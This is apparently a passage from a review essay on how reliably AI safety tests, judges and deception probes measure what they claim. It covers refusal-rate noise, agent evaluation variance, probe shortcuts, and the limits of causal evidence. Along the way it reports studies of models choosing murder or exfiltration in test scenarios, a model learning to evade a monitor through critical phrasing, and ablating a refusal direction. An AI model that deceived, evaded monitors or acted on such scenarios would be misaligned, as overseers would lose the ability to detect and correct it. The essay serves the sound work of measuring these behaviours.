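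The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 70B was the judge for the second column and Claude 3.5 Haiku for the third.

| Temperature | One response agrees with the five-seed verdict | Requests whose label changed across the five seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 5.1% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 12.7% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 17.2% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 23.6% |

The agreement figures are inflated because the single response is one of the five that determine the verdict. Suppose a model refuses a request half the time and complies the other half. Five responses will split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, and a response picked at random from those five will match their majority 69% of the time. A sixth response would match it only 50% of the time.

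Agreement also looks high because most requests were easy to refuse. Llama 3.1 8B refused in 83.1% of its responses, so two responses to different requests would get the same label about 71% of the time. Cohen's kappa would correct for this chance agreement, but Larsen reports kappa only for agreement between judges.

The figures in the third column depend on the number of repeats. If one response in 20 gets an unusual label, five responses have a 23% chance of including at least one such label and 20 responses have a 64% chance. A figure from five seeds therefore can't be compared with one from 20.

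Repeatability also depends on the scoring rule. Across all 20 responses, the label changed for an average of 24.9% of requests per model, but this fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals. Much of the instability was in requests that appeared to concern copyrighted material. Of these 112 requests, 89% had fewer than 16 of their 20 responses in agreement, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. A test with many borderline requests will therefore look less repeatable than one with few, even if the model and the judge are the same.

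The labels changed for some requests even at temperature 0. Llama 3.1 8B wrote five identical responses to 73.4% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B to only 17.6%. The variation probably comes from the same rounding differences that affect probe readings. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (Sun, Chen and Jiang, 2026) found a similar problem in larger commercial models. It asked GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 99 yes-or-no questions about ethnic communities that live across national borders, in English and in Chinese, and repeated each question three times at temperature 0. The answer was the same all three times for 331 (83.6%) of the 396 combinations of question, model and language. The share ranged from 98.0% for GPT-5.1 in English to 71.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2 in Chinese. Setting the temperature to 0 therefore doesn't ensure a repeatable answer, though these percentages come from factual questions and don't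 carry over to safety tests.

### Three responses or a hundred

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared a shallow test with a deep one. Both ran about 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark organised by type of risk, on GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. The shallow test took three responses per prompt at temperature 0. The deep test took 100 responses per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses and failed any that were harmful or incoherent, or that deflected a harmful request without explicitly refusing it.

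GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma looked almost equally safe in the shallow test, with scores of 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1. In the deep test at temperature 0, their failure rates were 7.8% and 19.5%. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing can hide meaningful differences between models.

That conclusion is hard to draw because the two tests used different scales. A response that deflects without refusing earns half a point on the shallow score but counts as a full failure in the failure rate. Applying the shallow scoring rule to the deep test's results gives GPT-OSS-20B about 0.92 and Gemma about 0.88, a much smaller gap than the failure rates suggest.

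Taking three responses per prompt instead of 100 makes an average noisier but doesn't systematically raise it. With 270 responses, the shallow scores should usually have been within about 0.03 of 0.92 and 0.88, but they were about 0.07 and 0.10 higher. Something other than the number of responses probably differed between the two tests.

The comparison between the models also depends heavily on the definition of failure. Gemma gave harmful answers 4.2 times as often as GPT-OSS-20B. The ratio rises to 11.4 if deflections also count as failures, then falls to 2.5 if incoherent answers count too. GPT-OSS-20B wrote incoherent answers 6.1% of the time, and Gemma essentially never did.

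Broadwater's *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes the same project with about 225 prompts, so it isn't independent evidence. With three responses per prompt, three of the models had failure rates of roughly 7% to 11%, and the fourth had a rate of 31.9%. The paper states that the ranking of the models changed in the deep test, but gives no figures for the new ranking. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate stabilised after 20 to 50 responses.

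A deep test is most useful for finding prompts on which a model fails occasionally. If a model fails 2% of the time on every prompt, 94% of prompts will show no failures in three responses, but only 13% will show none in 100, even though the average failure rate is 2% in both tests. Broadwater found that the share of prompts with no failures was lower in the deep test for all four models, as expected for any model that fails intermittently. Developers who compare models by that share need to take the same number of responses per prompt from each model.

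Higher temperatures make individual verdicts less repeatable, but they don't necessarily make a model fail more often. In Broadwater's deep test, three models' failure rates changed little between temperatures 0 and 0.8, and GPT-OSS-20B's fell from about 8% to about 3%.

### The judge

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured noise in the judge by keeping the responses fixed. It used 29 questions with two answers each. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each judged which answer was better 50 times per question, and scored every answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10.

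On average, GPT-4o-mini's choices differed from its own majority verdict 13.3% of the time, and GPT-4.1-mini's did so 13.9% of the time. Yagubyan calls this the flip rate. It isn't comparable with Larsen's measure, which counts a request if its label changes even once. The median flip rates were lower, at 4% and 6%, because most of the noise came from a minority of questions. For each judge, eight of the 29 questions had a flip rate above 20%. At temperature 0, the average flip rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%.

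The ICCs of the 1-to-10 scores were 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, so 42% and 23% of the variation was noise. These figures may understate how repeatable a safety test would be. Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4, and an ICC tends to be low when the items hardly differ. Deciding whether an agent deleted a log file should be easier than scoring such similar answers. The order of the two answers also varied at random between trials, so some of the flips may reflect a preference for whichever answer came first.

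The judge's instructions also made a difference. Yagubyan wrote two versions that were meant to be equivalent, although one added step-by-step directions, and tried both on ten questions. The majority verdict changed in five of the 20 combinations of judge and question. Each majority came from only 20 trials, so chance could explain some of the changes where the two answers were nearly tied.

Larsen's data allow a similar check on a safety judge. Some requests received five identical responses at temperature 0, so any difference between the labels for those responses must have come from the judge. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave mixed labels for one of 643 such requests to Llama 3.1 8B (0.2%) and nine of 154 to Qwen 2.5 7B (5.8%). The judge and its instructions were the same for both models, so an estimate of judge noise from one model's responses may not hold for another's. The judge ran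 at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably caused some of the noise.

Repeating a test averages out random errors like these, but it can't remove a consistent difference between judges. In Larsen's study, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled the same 35,005 responses and agreed on 89.1% of them, with a kappa of 0.62. Llama labelled 5.6% of the responses as compliance, and Claude 8.3%.

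For rare behaviour, a consistent error can dominate the result. If the true rate is r, and the judge catches a share c of bad responses and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, the measured rate will on average be

measured rate = r × c + (1 − r) × f

With r = 2%, c = 90% and f = 1%, the measured rate is 2.8%. If the true rate falls to 0.1%, the measured rate is still 1.1%, about 11 times the true rate. More runs would not correct this error, and they would make the evaluator more confident in the wrong figure.

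An error of this kind would matter less for comparing two models if it affected both equally, but it may not. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) measured how often models acting as agents in test scenarios chose murder or exfiltration (smuggling out data). It reports that an earlier judge, GPT-4.1, had flagged about twice as many murders as it should have, and that the size of the error differed between the model versions being compared.

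### Wording and format

A reworded scenario is a parallel form only if the correct response stays the same. Lin cites a test of whether GPT-4 could track another person's false belief, in which accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object was placed *on* a box instead of *in* it. Lin takes this as evidence that the model relied on superficial cues. But an object on a box is in plain view, which can change what the other person believes, so the two versions aren't parallel forms. The drop may reflect poor reasoning, but it doesn't measure the test's reliability.

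A better example, also from Lin, is a test by Strachan and colleagues (2024) of whether models recognise social blunders. GPT-4 failed when the question was "Did they know?" but succeeded when it was whether they more likely knew or didn't know, although the story and the correct answer were the same. GPT-4 had apparently avoided committing to an answer without high certainty. A deception test that asks a model to account for its actions could be similarly sensitive to wording.

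Some changes of format have little effect. When Sun and colleagues changed "Yes or No" to "No or Yes" in their instruction, 328 of 331 answers stayed the same. However, they tested this change only on questions that had already received the same answer three times, and those answers were probably the least likely to change.

Running one wording more times doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in 8% of 1,000 runs under one wording and in 3% of 1,000 runs under another. Each rate is precise to within about two percentage points, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance. Neither wording is the correct one, and a developer who tried only one couldn't know that the other gives a different rate. The examples from Lin and from Sun and colleagues concern psychological and factual questions, so they don't show how large such differences are in tests for sabotage or deception.

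### The software around the model

Lin considers unannounced model updates the greatest threat to repeating a result at temperature 0, and recommends using an API that lets researchers select an exact model version. Web interfaces often don't allow this, and may carry over memory or custom instructions from earlier sessions.

Software can also make a test look more reliable than it is. Some research systems save a model's response and return it when they receive an identical prompt. Ten "repeats" would then be ten copies of one response, so they would agree perfectly. Lin suggests turning this feature off or adding a unique identifier to each prompt.

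*Shared SFT Lessons* reports a case where results shifted between sessions. Two versions of a model appeared to differ by 0.083 in their rate of harmful actions when tested in different batches, but by only 0.002 when tested together. The rates came from about 300 runs for murder and 300 for exfiltration. If this comparison used those numbers, the first gap was nearly three times its standard error or more, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain it.

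The researchers now test versions in the same session where possible. Otherwise, they include the unchanged base model in every batch and combine results only if its rate matches earlier measurements. Medical laboratories similarly run a control sample with each batch of blood tests.

A test's result can also depend on how it handles missing verdicts. If the judge's answer is unreadable, Larsen excludes the response and Broadwater counts it as a failure. *Shared SFT Lessons* reports no overall rate if any call to the judge fails. The choice hardly mattered for Larsen or Broadwater, because fewer than 0.1% of Larsen's verdicts and none of Broadwater's were unreadable. It could matter a great deal if a judge often refused to assess violent transcripts.

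### Agents that take many steps

An agent's early actions affect what it sees and does later, so a small difference at the start can lead to a different outcome. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) makes this point and adds that it becomes harder to assume observations are independent. If two runs have a 2% chance of diverging at each of 30 steps, they have a 55% chance of staying on the same path throughout. An evaluator can't estimate an agent test's reliability by multiplying the reliability of single responses, because agents sometimes recover from a bad step and sometimes make it worse.

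*Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) tested a document-search agent already in use at a company by asking it each of 739 questions ten times. It found that most differences between runs began when the agent planned what to look up.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, using three models and two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps). The score from a single pass through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0.

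Even a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points implies that two runs disagree on many individual problems. If a model solves a problem with probability p, two runs disagree about it with probability 2p(1 − p), and the problem contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the total number solved. Assuming that the problems vary independently, a standard deviation of 0.015 across 500 problems means that two runs disagree on 2 × 500 × 0.015², or about 22%, of them.

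*AgentLens* (2026) tested one coding agent five times. The agent's overall score averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.9. But of the 32 combinations of task and simulated user, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and gave mixed results on the other 16. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another.

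The ICC also varies widely. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) reports values from 0.30 to 0.77 for different models on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants. At 0.30, 70% of the variation in single-run scores is noise. The paper calculates the ICC across tasks, so it describes how well one run separates easy tasks from hard ones. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) instead calculates an ICC across configurations of an agent, which describes how well one run separates better configurations from worse ones. A test can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

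More capable models won't necessarily give more consistent results. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, which it measured partly by consistency between runs.

Rabanser and colleagues also measured safety, including the severity of agents' errors. But the figures given here for variation between an agent's runs all describe how well agents do their tasks, not how often they do harm. The amount of variation could be quite different for sabotage or exfiltration, especially if the behaviour is rare.

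Run-to-run variation can also make a useless safety fix look effective if the fix is tested only on past failures, because some of them would improve on a rerun anyway. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that when 50 tasks were repeated under identical conditions, scores varied on 18% to 46% of them, depending on the model. When scores changed, recorded successes tended to get worse and recorded failures tended to get better. These changes nearly cancelled out across all tasks, so the average score barely moved.

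Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs in each of 100 scenarios. A developer runs each scenario once, sees about ten failures, retrains the model and reruns only those ten scenarios. Even if the retraining did nothing, only about one of the ten will fail again, so the developer may wrongly conclude that it worked. The developer could avoid this mistake by rerunning all 100 scenarios, or by rerunning the ten on the old model as well.

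## How is a repeatable result mistaken for a predictive one?

A developer who gets the same result from a test twice may be tempted to trust it as a forecast of what the model will do after release. Repeatability does matter, because reliability caps the correlation between a score and an outcome. The cap comes from this formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the outcome)

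The true correlation is the one researchers would find if they measured the score and the outcome without noise. If it is 0.5, and the reliability is 0.6 for the test and 0.8 for the record of outcomes, the observed correlation will be 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.8), or about 0.35.

The square root appears because noise widens the spread of the scores without changing their covariance with the outcome. If the test's reliability is 0.6, the standard deviation of the noisy scores is 1/√0.6 times that of the noise-free scores. A correlation divides the covariance by both standard deviations, so noise in the test multiplies it by √0.6, and noise in the outcome, whose reliability is 0.8, multiplies it by √0.8.

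Making this test perfectly repeatable would raise the observed correlation from 0.35 to 0.45. If the true correlation were zero, greater repeatability would not raise it at all. For example, the number of letters in a model's name is perfectly repeatable, but there is no reason to expect it to predict sabotage.

The formula assumes that errors in the test are unrelated to errors in the outcome. If the same judge scores both, its mistakes may push both scores in the same direction, which can make the observed correlation higher than the true one.

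The audits below examined selected cases, so they show how each mistake can happen but not how common it is.

### A stable score that reads a surface cue

One developer trained a probe to detect whether a model believed someone was monitoring it. The probe separated monitored from unmonitored conversations with an AUROC of 1.00. When the developer deleted one tag from the prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.50, while deleting a random stretch of text of the same length hardly changed it. Repeated runs gave similar results. The developer concluded that the probe was detecting text in the prompt rather than the model's beliefs.

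That may be right, but the deletion alone doesn't establish it. In this experiment, the tag was the model's evidence that someone was monitoring it, so even a perfect probe for that belief would have fallen to 0.50 once the tag was deleted. A better check would announce the monitoring in different words, or put the tag where it doesn't indicate monitoring, such as in a passage the model has to translate. A probe that reads the belief should respond in the first case but not in the second.

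The same risk exists whenever a researcher builds a probe from two sets of prompts. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) computes its direction as the difference between average activations in testing contexts and in deployment contexts. Any other consistent difference between the two sets also becomes part of the direction. The paper removed one of these differences by balancing how often options A and B appeared in its training data, but researchers can only balance the differences they think of.

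Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, could test for this more cleanly because they could change the relevant information without changing the rest of the case. They studied detectors that judge whether a case breaks a written rule. For example, a company might keep personal data for 400 days when the rule requires deletion within 90. Their own probe scored each case by its position along the difference between the average activations for compliant and violating texts.

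Across 20 regulatory areas, this probe had an average AUROC of 0.952. The average was 0.955 when the rule was deleted and the probe refitted, and also 0.955 when a rule from a different area was substituted. With the rule but no case, it fell to 0.563. The probe had apparently learned to recognise cases that sound like violations. A direction fitted to the sentiment of film reviews did nearly as well on the same cases, with an average AUROC of 0.914.

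These problems can be present even when results are repeatable. The software reproduced earlier results exactly, and when Sadhu and colleagues fine-tuned a model and refitted the probe, the probe's AUROC stayed within 0.007 of its original value.

Some benchmarks contributed to this mistake because a detector can do well on them without applying any rule. On four of seven public compliance benchmarks, a classifier that used only word frequencies and never saw the rule had an AUROC of about 0.90 or higher.

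Sadhu and colleagues then built a benchmark where this shortcut fails. Each group contains two rules and two cases, and swapping the rule reverses the correct answer for both cases. For example, keeping data for 400 days violates a rule to delete it within 90 days, but keeping it for 60 days does not. If the rule is instead to keep data for at least a year, only the 60-day case is a violation. Random guessing gets all four answers right in 6.25% of groups.

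| Detector | AUROC | Groups with all four answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.500 | 0% |
| Original probe, on three models | 0.50–0.54 | 0–3.5% |
| Best probe retrained on this benchmark | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Guard model designed to read the rule | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Language-model judge, one-token answer | 0.507 | 0% |
| Same judge, reasoning step by step | 0.849 | 74.4% |

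The last row comes from a sample of 40 of the 200 groups. It shows that the benchmark is solvable, but it isn't a fair comparison of methods because the judge used much more computation in that condition.

When Sadhu and colleagues replaced the governing clause with its permissive counterpart, the guard model changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases, although it had seemed to use the rule. In a separate test, it correctly identified the governing clause in 91–95% of cases.

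It may not matter that the detector ignores the rule if a company only wants to flag bad-sounding cases for a person to review. But if the rule changes, the detector will probably keep giving the old verdicts, as repeatably as before.

### Artificial groups in place of natural ones

Natural examples of dishonest models are hard to find, so researchers make their own. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong ones. Probes separated the two versions' activations with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 for every model. Zolfaghari trained only one model with three seeds, and its AUROC reached 1.000 at the same layer each time.

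In this design, the label "dishonest" only identifies which of the two models produced an answer. Each group had up to 800 answers, all from a single fine-tuned model, so a probe could succeed by detecting any difference between the two models.

Zolfaghari tested for this by fine-tuning two more versions of each model on random datasets unrelated to honesty. Probes separated these versions with AUROCs of about 0.99 to 1.00, so fine-tuning alone leaves a detectable trace. The direction that separated the control models was nearly perpendicular to the "dishonesty" direction, with an average cosine below 0.05. This is some evidence that the dishonesty probe wasn't detecting the same trace. But the trace may differ for every pair of fine-tuned models, in which case the two directions would be nearly perpendicular even if the dishonesty probe detected only fine-tuning.

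The results on new questions are also hard to interpret. The probes transferred well to exam questions from a different collection, with an AUROC above 0.99 for four of the five models, but the AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.59 on reworded versions of the original type of question. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends heavily on wording, but a direction that depended only on wording shouldn't transfer to different questions. A fingerprint might explain the transfer, since the same two models produced both sets of activations.

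Zolfaghari calls the trained behaviour "synthetic dishonesty" and doesn't claim that the models know the right answer and hide it. It would be a mistake to take 0.9997 as the chance of catching a model that became deceptive in some other way. A more informative experiment would train several honest and several dishonest models by different methods, then test the probe on models left out of its training.

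### Labels that don't establish deception

Even natural examples need labels. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

**Behaviour that looks deceptive may be a reflex.** A stick insect deceives predators without trying to. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets the door opened, without any idea of what its owner believes. Smith and colleagues describe a model trained to summarise loan applications. Its rewards favoured some nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not catch, but it could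 have done this out of habit rather than as part of a plan.

A model that treats a test scenario as fiction may be playing a part rather than trying to deceive anyone. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model is a secret service agent who has to answer the President's questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that the documents were safe, but also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a novel. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would probably write prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. They have similar doubts about the insider-trading scenario, in which the model plays a trading bot.

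**The prompt may change what the model believes.** Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen. Calling that claim a lie assumes that Gemini still represented itself as Gemini.

A labelling rule can be perfectly repeatable in all three situations. MASK marks an answer as dishonest if it contradicts a fact in the prompt, and anyone who applies this rule to the secret service agent example will get the same label.

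Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that this ambiguity affects probes in practice. They ran two deception probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on responses that contained falsehoods but no intent to deceive, including sarcasm, games in which the user asked for wrong answers only, and translations of a deceptive line. The probes often raised alarms. These alarms are mistakes for a detector of deceptive intent, though many would be correct for a detector of false statements.

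Smith and colleagues consider five ways around the labelling problem:

- Researchers could look for any statement that the model knows to be false, whatever its purpose. Such statements are easier to elicit, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes.
- They could use the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. A written plan to deceive makes a clear label. But a detector tested only on such cases may be recognising written plans, and could miss a model that deceives without writing one.
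- They could train a belief into the model, for example with documents that treat it as fact. They would then have to check that the training worked, which brings back the original problem.
- They could study agents at work, whose actions may contradict what they say. This gives better evidence of belief, but also leaves more possible explanations for each action.
- They could train detectors on simple deception and hope that they generalise. They might, but nobody can confirm it without confidently labelled examples of strategic deception.

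These difficulties are most serious for claims about intent. To learn whether users come away with false beliefs, a developer can question them without determining whether the model meant to mislead them. That outcome is different from strategic deception, and the developer should give it a different name.

### A consistent judge treated as a correct one

Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to score treatment plans for 19 fictional rheumatology patients. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a board of specialists had each written a plan for every patient. Gemini scored each plan twice against a published guideline, at temperature 0. The intraclass correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.83 for whether the plan followed the guideline's recommendations and 0.77 for whether evidence supported its reasoning.

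GPT-4 averaged 2.11 for evidence on a scale from 1 to 3, and the specialists averaged 1.95. With only 19 plans each, the difference could be due to chance. But Tempest-Walters also identifies a systematic cause. The judge could credit only evidence in the guideline it was given, and the specialists sometimes relied on evidence from elsewhere. Scoring the plans again would repeat this error. Tempest-Walters therefore treats reliability as necessary and leaves validity, including whether the scores track harm, to later studies.

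A judge can also look accurate because one answer is nearly always right. If 95 of 100 responses are safe, a judge that labels every response safe will be 95% accurate and will give the same labels on every run, but it will miss all five dangerous responses.

In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, Reynolds (2026) had a language model judge 54 responses to 18 test items, many of which contained conflicting or quoted instructions. The model's labels matched Reynolds's for 66.7% to 98.1% of responses, depending on the question, but most of these figures were close to what a judge would get by always choosing the most common label. On the responses that Reynolds had labelled as a safety risk, the model's label never exactly matched Reynolds's. Reynolds then tried three judge models, each with two different amounts of information. None of the six combinations found more than two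 of the 11 responses that Reynolds had marked as partial successes. The sample was small and the labels were one person's provisional judgements, so some of the mistakes may be Reynolds's. Whoever was mistaken, agreement between the judge models wouldn't have revealed the problem.

Some judges may be consistent because they don't follow their instructions. Reynolds cites a study by Alloula and colleagues (2026) that gave judges modified definitions of safety. The judges changed an average of 5% of their verdicts, but applying the new definitions faithfully would have changed more than 15%.

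DeceptionBench, another test for deception, reports 97.1% agreement between its judge and human readers. However, Gupta and colleagues found that 18% of its scenario prompts lacked the facts needed to establish the truth. A person and a model can agree about such a case without either having enough information to judge it correctly.

### One test used as the outcome for another

A researcher might run a probe on the insider-trading scenario, compare its scores with a judge's verdicts, and report that the probe predicts deception with an AUROC of 0.95. The probe and the judge assess the same response, so the AUROC measures their agreement about a constructed situation and doesn't show that the probe predicts deception in deployment.

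It's tempting to fill the gap with a second result. If the probe agrees with the test, and the test predicts harm in deployment, then surely the probe predicts harm as well. But correlations don't chain together like this. If the probe's correlation with the test is *a* and the test's correlation with harm is *b*, the correlation between the probe and harm can be anywhere in the range

*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

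If a probe's scores have a correlation of 0.7 with a behavioural test, and the test has a correlation of 0.7 with harm, the correlation between the probe and harm can be anywhere from −0.02 to 1. The probe could be an excellent predictor of harm or useless, because the part of the test that it tracks may not be the part related to harm. If both correlations are 0.8, the lower limit rises to 0.28.

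Shared surface cues can inflate the agreement between a probe and a judge. Suppose response length accounts for 60% of the variance in both the probe's scores and the judge's, longer responses score higher on both, and the scores are otherwise uncorrelated. The correlation between them will be 0.6, even if neither instrument responds to deception. Making both instruments more repeatable wouldn't reveal that the agreement comes from length.

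A probe that matches the results of one test may not match those of another. When Sadhu and colleagues trained probes on safety benchmarks and applied them to compliance benchmarks, or the reverse, the AUROCs were about 0.5. When they held out one benchmark at a time and trained on all the others, the average AUROC was 0.728, the same as for a word-frequency classifier.

Comparing a probe with a behavioural test is still a sensible early check, especially when no deployment outcomes exist. The researcher needs to report the result as agreement with that test.

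### Blaming the signal for a noisy instrument

The opposite mistake is to find no statistically significant correlation between a score and an outcome and conclude that the signal is useless. In the example at the start of this section, noise reduced a true correlation of 0.5 to 0.35. With 20 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant at the 5% level. A study of that size would miss the relation about 38% of the time without noise and about 68% of the time with it.

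Researchers can correct for noise by dividing the observed correlation by √(reliability of the test × reliability of the outcome), but they must also divide the bounds of its confidence interval by the same factor. Suppose the observed correlation across the 20 models is 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.40 to 0.48. The correction widens the interval to about −0.58 to 0.70, which is compatible with a strong relation in either direction.

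The correction also needs the right reliability estimate. If the outcome depends on new responses, an estimate from rerunning a probe on saved text is too high because it leaves out the variation between responses.

Cases that are too similar can also hide a relation. Tempest-Walters's judge also rated how much harm a wrong decision could do. Its two ratings agreed 88% of the time, but the ICC was only 0.16, because 52 of the 57 plans fell into the highest category. Ratings that vary so little would probably predict little in that sample, but they might predict much better in one that included minor cases.

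The same problems affect experiments that change a model's activations to see whether its behaviour changes. In steering, researchers add a probe's direction to the activations while the model writes. Zolfaghari did this with the "dishonesty" direction and measured what share of 60 answers were wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B, 53% were wrong without steering, 80% with a push towards dishonesty, and 78% with an equal push the other way. In the examples Zolfaghari read, most of the steered text was the same few tokens repeated. The effects on the other models were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. Zolfaghari rightly treats the experiment as evidence neither for nor against a causal role for the direction.

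An experiment may also be unable to detect an effect in one direction. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear probe recovered the truth perfectly, but small doses of steering had no consistent effect on how often the model told the truth to a rival. The model never told rivals the truth without steering, so the experiment could only have detected an increase.

Noise can't always explain a missing correlation between test scores and outcomes, though. If a test has a reliability of 0.9 for the relevant kind of variation, the outcomes are well recorded, and a large and varied sample still shows no correlation, the signal probably doesn't predict that outcome.

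### Does a useful probe have to be causal?

Researchers disagree about whether a safety probe needs evidence from interventions on the model. The developer who audited the monitoring probe argues that it does, and judged the published evidence for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probes insufficient because it included no interventions. Gupta and colleagues ask for interventions before anyone claims that an internal state causes a behaviour. They distinguish between behavioural evidence of what a model does, functional evidence of the effects, and causal-mechanistic evidence of why it happens.

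The usual interventions are steering and ablation, which removes a direction from the activations. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Arditi and colleagues (2024) as a good example. Ablating one direction stopped models from refusing harmful requests, while their general capabilities stayed close to normal.

An accurate probe may not have found a cause of the behaviour it predicts. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split activations into separate features, then intervened on groups of features that a truthfulness probe used. Its results suggest that many of these features reflect the behaviour without driving it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) therefore recommends combining probing with steering. Even successful steering leaves some doubt. *a necessity check for linear safety probes* points out that a hard enough push along a merely correlated direction can change the model's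 behaviour. Ablating the direction helps to test whether the model normally uses it.

Statistical significance doesn't make a result predictive either. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (2026) tested the effect of removing directions associated with a model giving in and changing its answer. Removing a direction with a statistically significant validation score of 0.632 had no effect, nor did removing one that scored 0.710. Removing one that scored 0.778 reduced the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. With only three models, these results may reflect differences between the models as much as the quality of the directions.

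A marker doesn't have to cause an outcome to predict it. A falling barometer can warn of a storm without causing one, and HDL cholesterol predicts heart disease, although drugs that raise HDL haven't prevented the disease. Smith and colleagues accept that a detector could work by picking up a by-product of deception. Gupta and colleagues say that a feature may still be useful for detection even if steering with it fails, though the failure does weaken claims about mechanism.

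So much of the disagreement disappears once the claim is specific:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Are steering and ablation needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The score identifies risky conversations for this model version and these users | Outcomes from such conversations, recorded without using the probe | No |
| The score responds to deception and not to wording or role-play | Inputs that change one while keeping the others the same | No |
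| The model uses this direction to produce the behaviour | Steering and ablation, compared with random directions | Yes |
| Training the model to lower the score will reduce harm | Retraining, followed by a measure of harm that doesn't use the probe | They may help, but can't replace the retraining experiment |

Researchers disagree about how far to trust a non-causal marker when conditions change. Smith and colleagues compare relying on such a marker to questioning a suspect, which works partly because liars tend to be stressed, so it would miss a calm liar. A model that needs a causal direction to deceive can't simply stop using it and still deceive, but steering and ablation on today's model don't show that a retrained model will still need that direction. For a monitor on one model version, a direct test on new kinds of conversation is probably more useful than a steering experiment.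 Evidence about mechanism would help support a claim that the monitor will work on future models, but the developer would still have to test those models.

### Validity belongs to a use

One objection is that the two-stage scheme itself encourages these mistakes, because it suggests that a test becomes "validated" once it passes both stages. The psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity is a judgement about how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation and use of a test's scores, not a property of the test. On this view, repeatability, label quality and correlation with outcomes are all parts of one argument, which has to be made again for each new use.

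Reynolds applies a similar principle to the 18-item AI benchmark, which is meant for finding faults in test items, judges and particular model set-ups. Reynolds says that using it to certify a model for deployment or to rank companies would be a new interpretation and use, and would need its own evidence. A result can also lose its support when a new model version changes the behaviour under test, or when a new instruction to the judge changes the measurement. Evidence that the behaviour is unchanged doesn't show that the measurement still works, or vice versa.

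The medical scheme partly answers the objection by tying clinical validation to a stated purpose, called the context of use. Messick's point also applies to analytical validation, because the purpose determines how much noise is acceptable and which changes in the input should not change the score. Sadhu and colleagues' probe may be good enough to choose which cases a lawyer reads first, but it is not good enough to decide whether a case breaks a particular rule, even though its formula and repeatability are the same in both uses.

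Keeping the stages separate still helps identify what went wrong. Collecting more deployment outcomes won't fix a score that changes when nothing relevant has changed, and running the test more often won't help if the score is stable but unrelated to harm. Separating the stages doesn't justify calling a probe "validated" without naming the model, the users and the decision.

The strength of evidence needed should also depend on the decision. Gupta and colleagues address the objection that waiting for rigorous evidence could be dangerous when the possible harm is catastrophic. They reply that behavioural evidence alone can justify monitoring, further investigation or disclosure of a problem. In their view, evidence of downstream effects strengthens the case for restricting deployment, and causal evidence is needed only for safety cases that must hold under changed conditions. A developer can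 therefore act on a probe's alarm before anyone has shown that it predicts harm, as long as the developer doesn't claim that an alarm proves the model is deceptive or that the absence of one proves it is safe.

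## Do probe readings predict what a model goes on to do?

Probes can aim at three different targets, and an AUROC looks the same whichever one it describes:

- **A property of the input**, such as whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack.
- **A property of output that the model has already written**, such as whether an answer is deceptive.
- **The model's future action**, such as whether an agent will obey a malicious instruction that it has just read.

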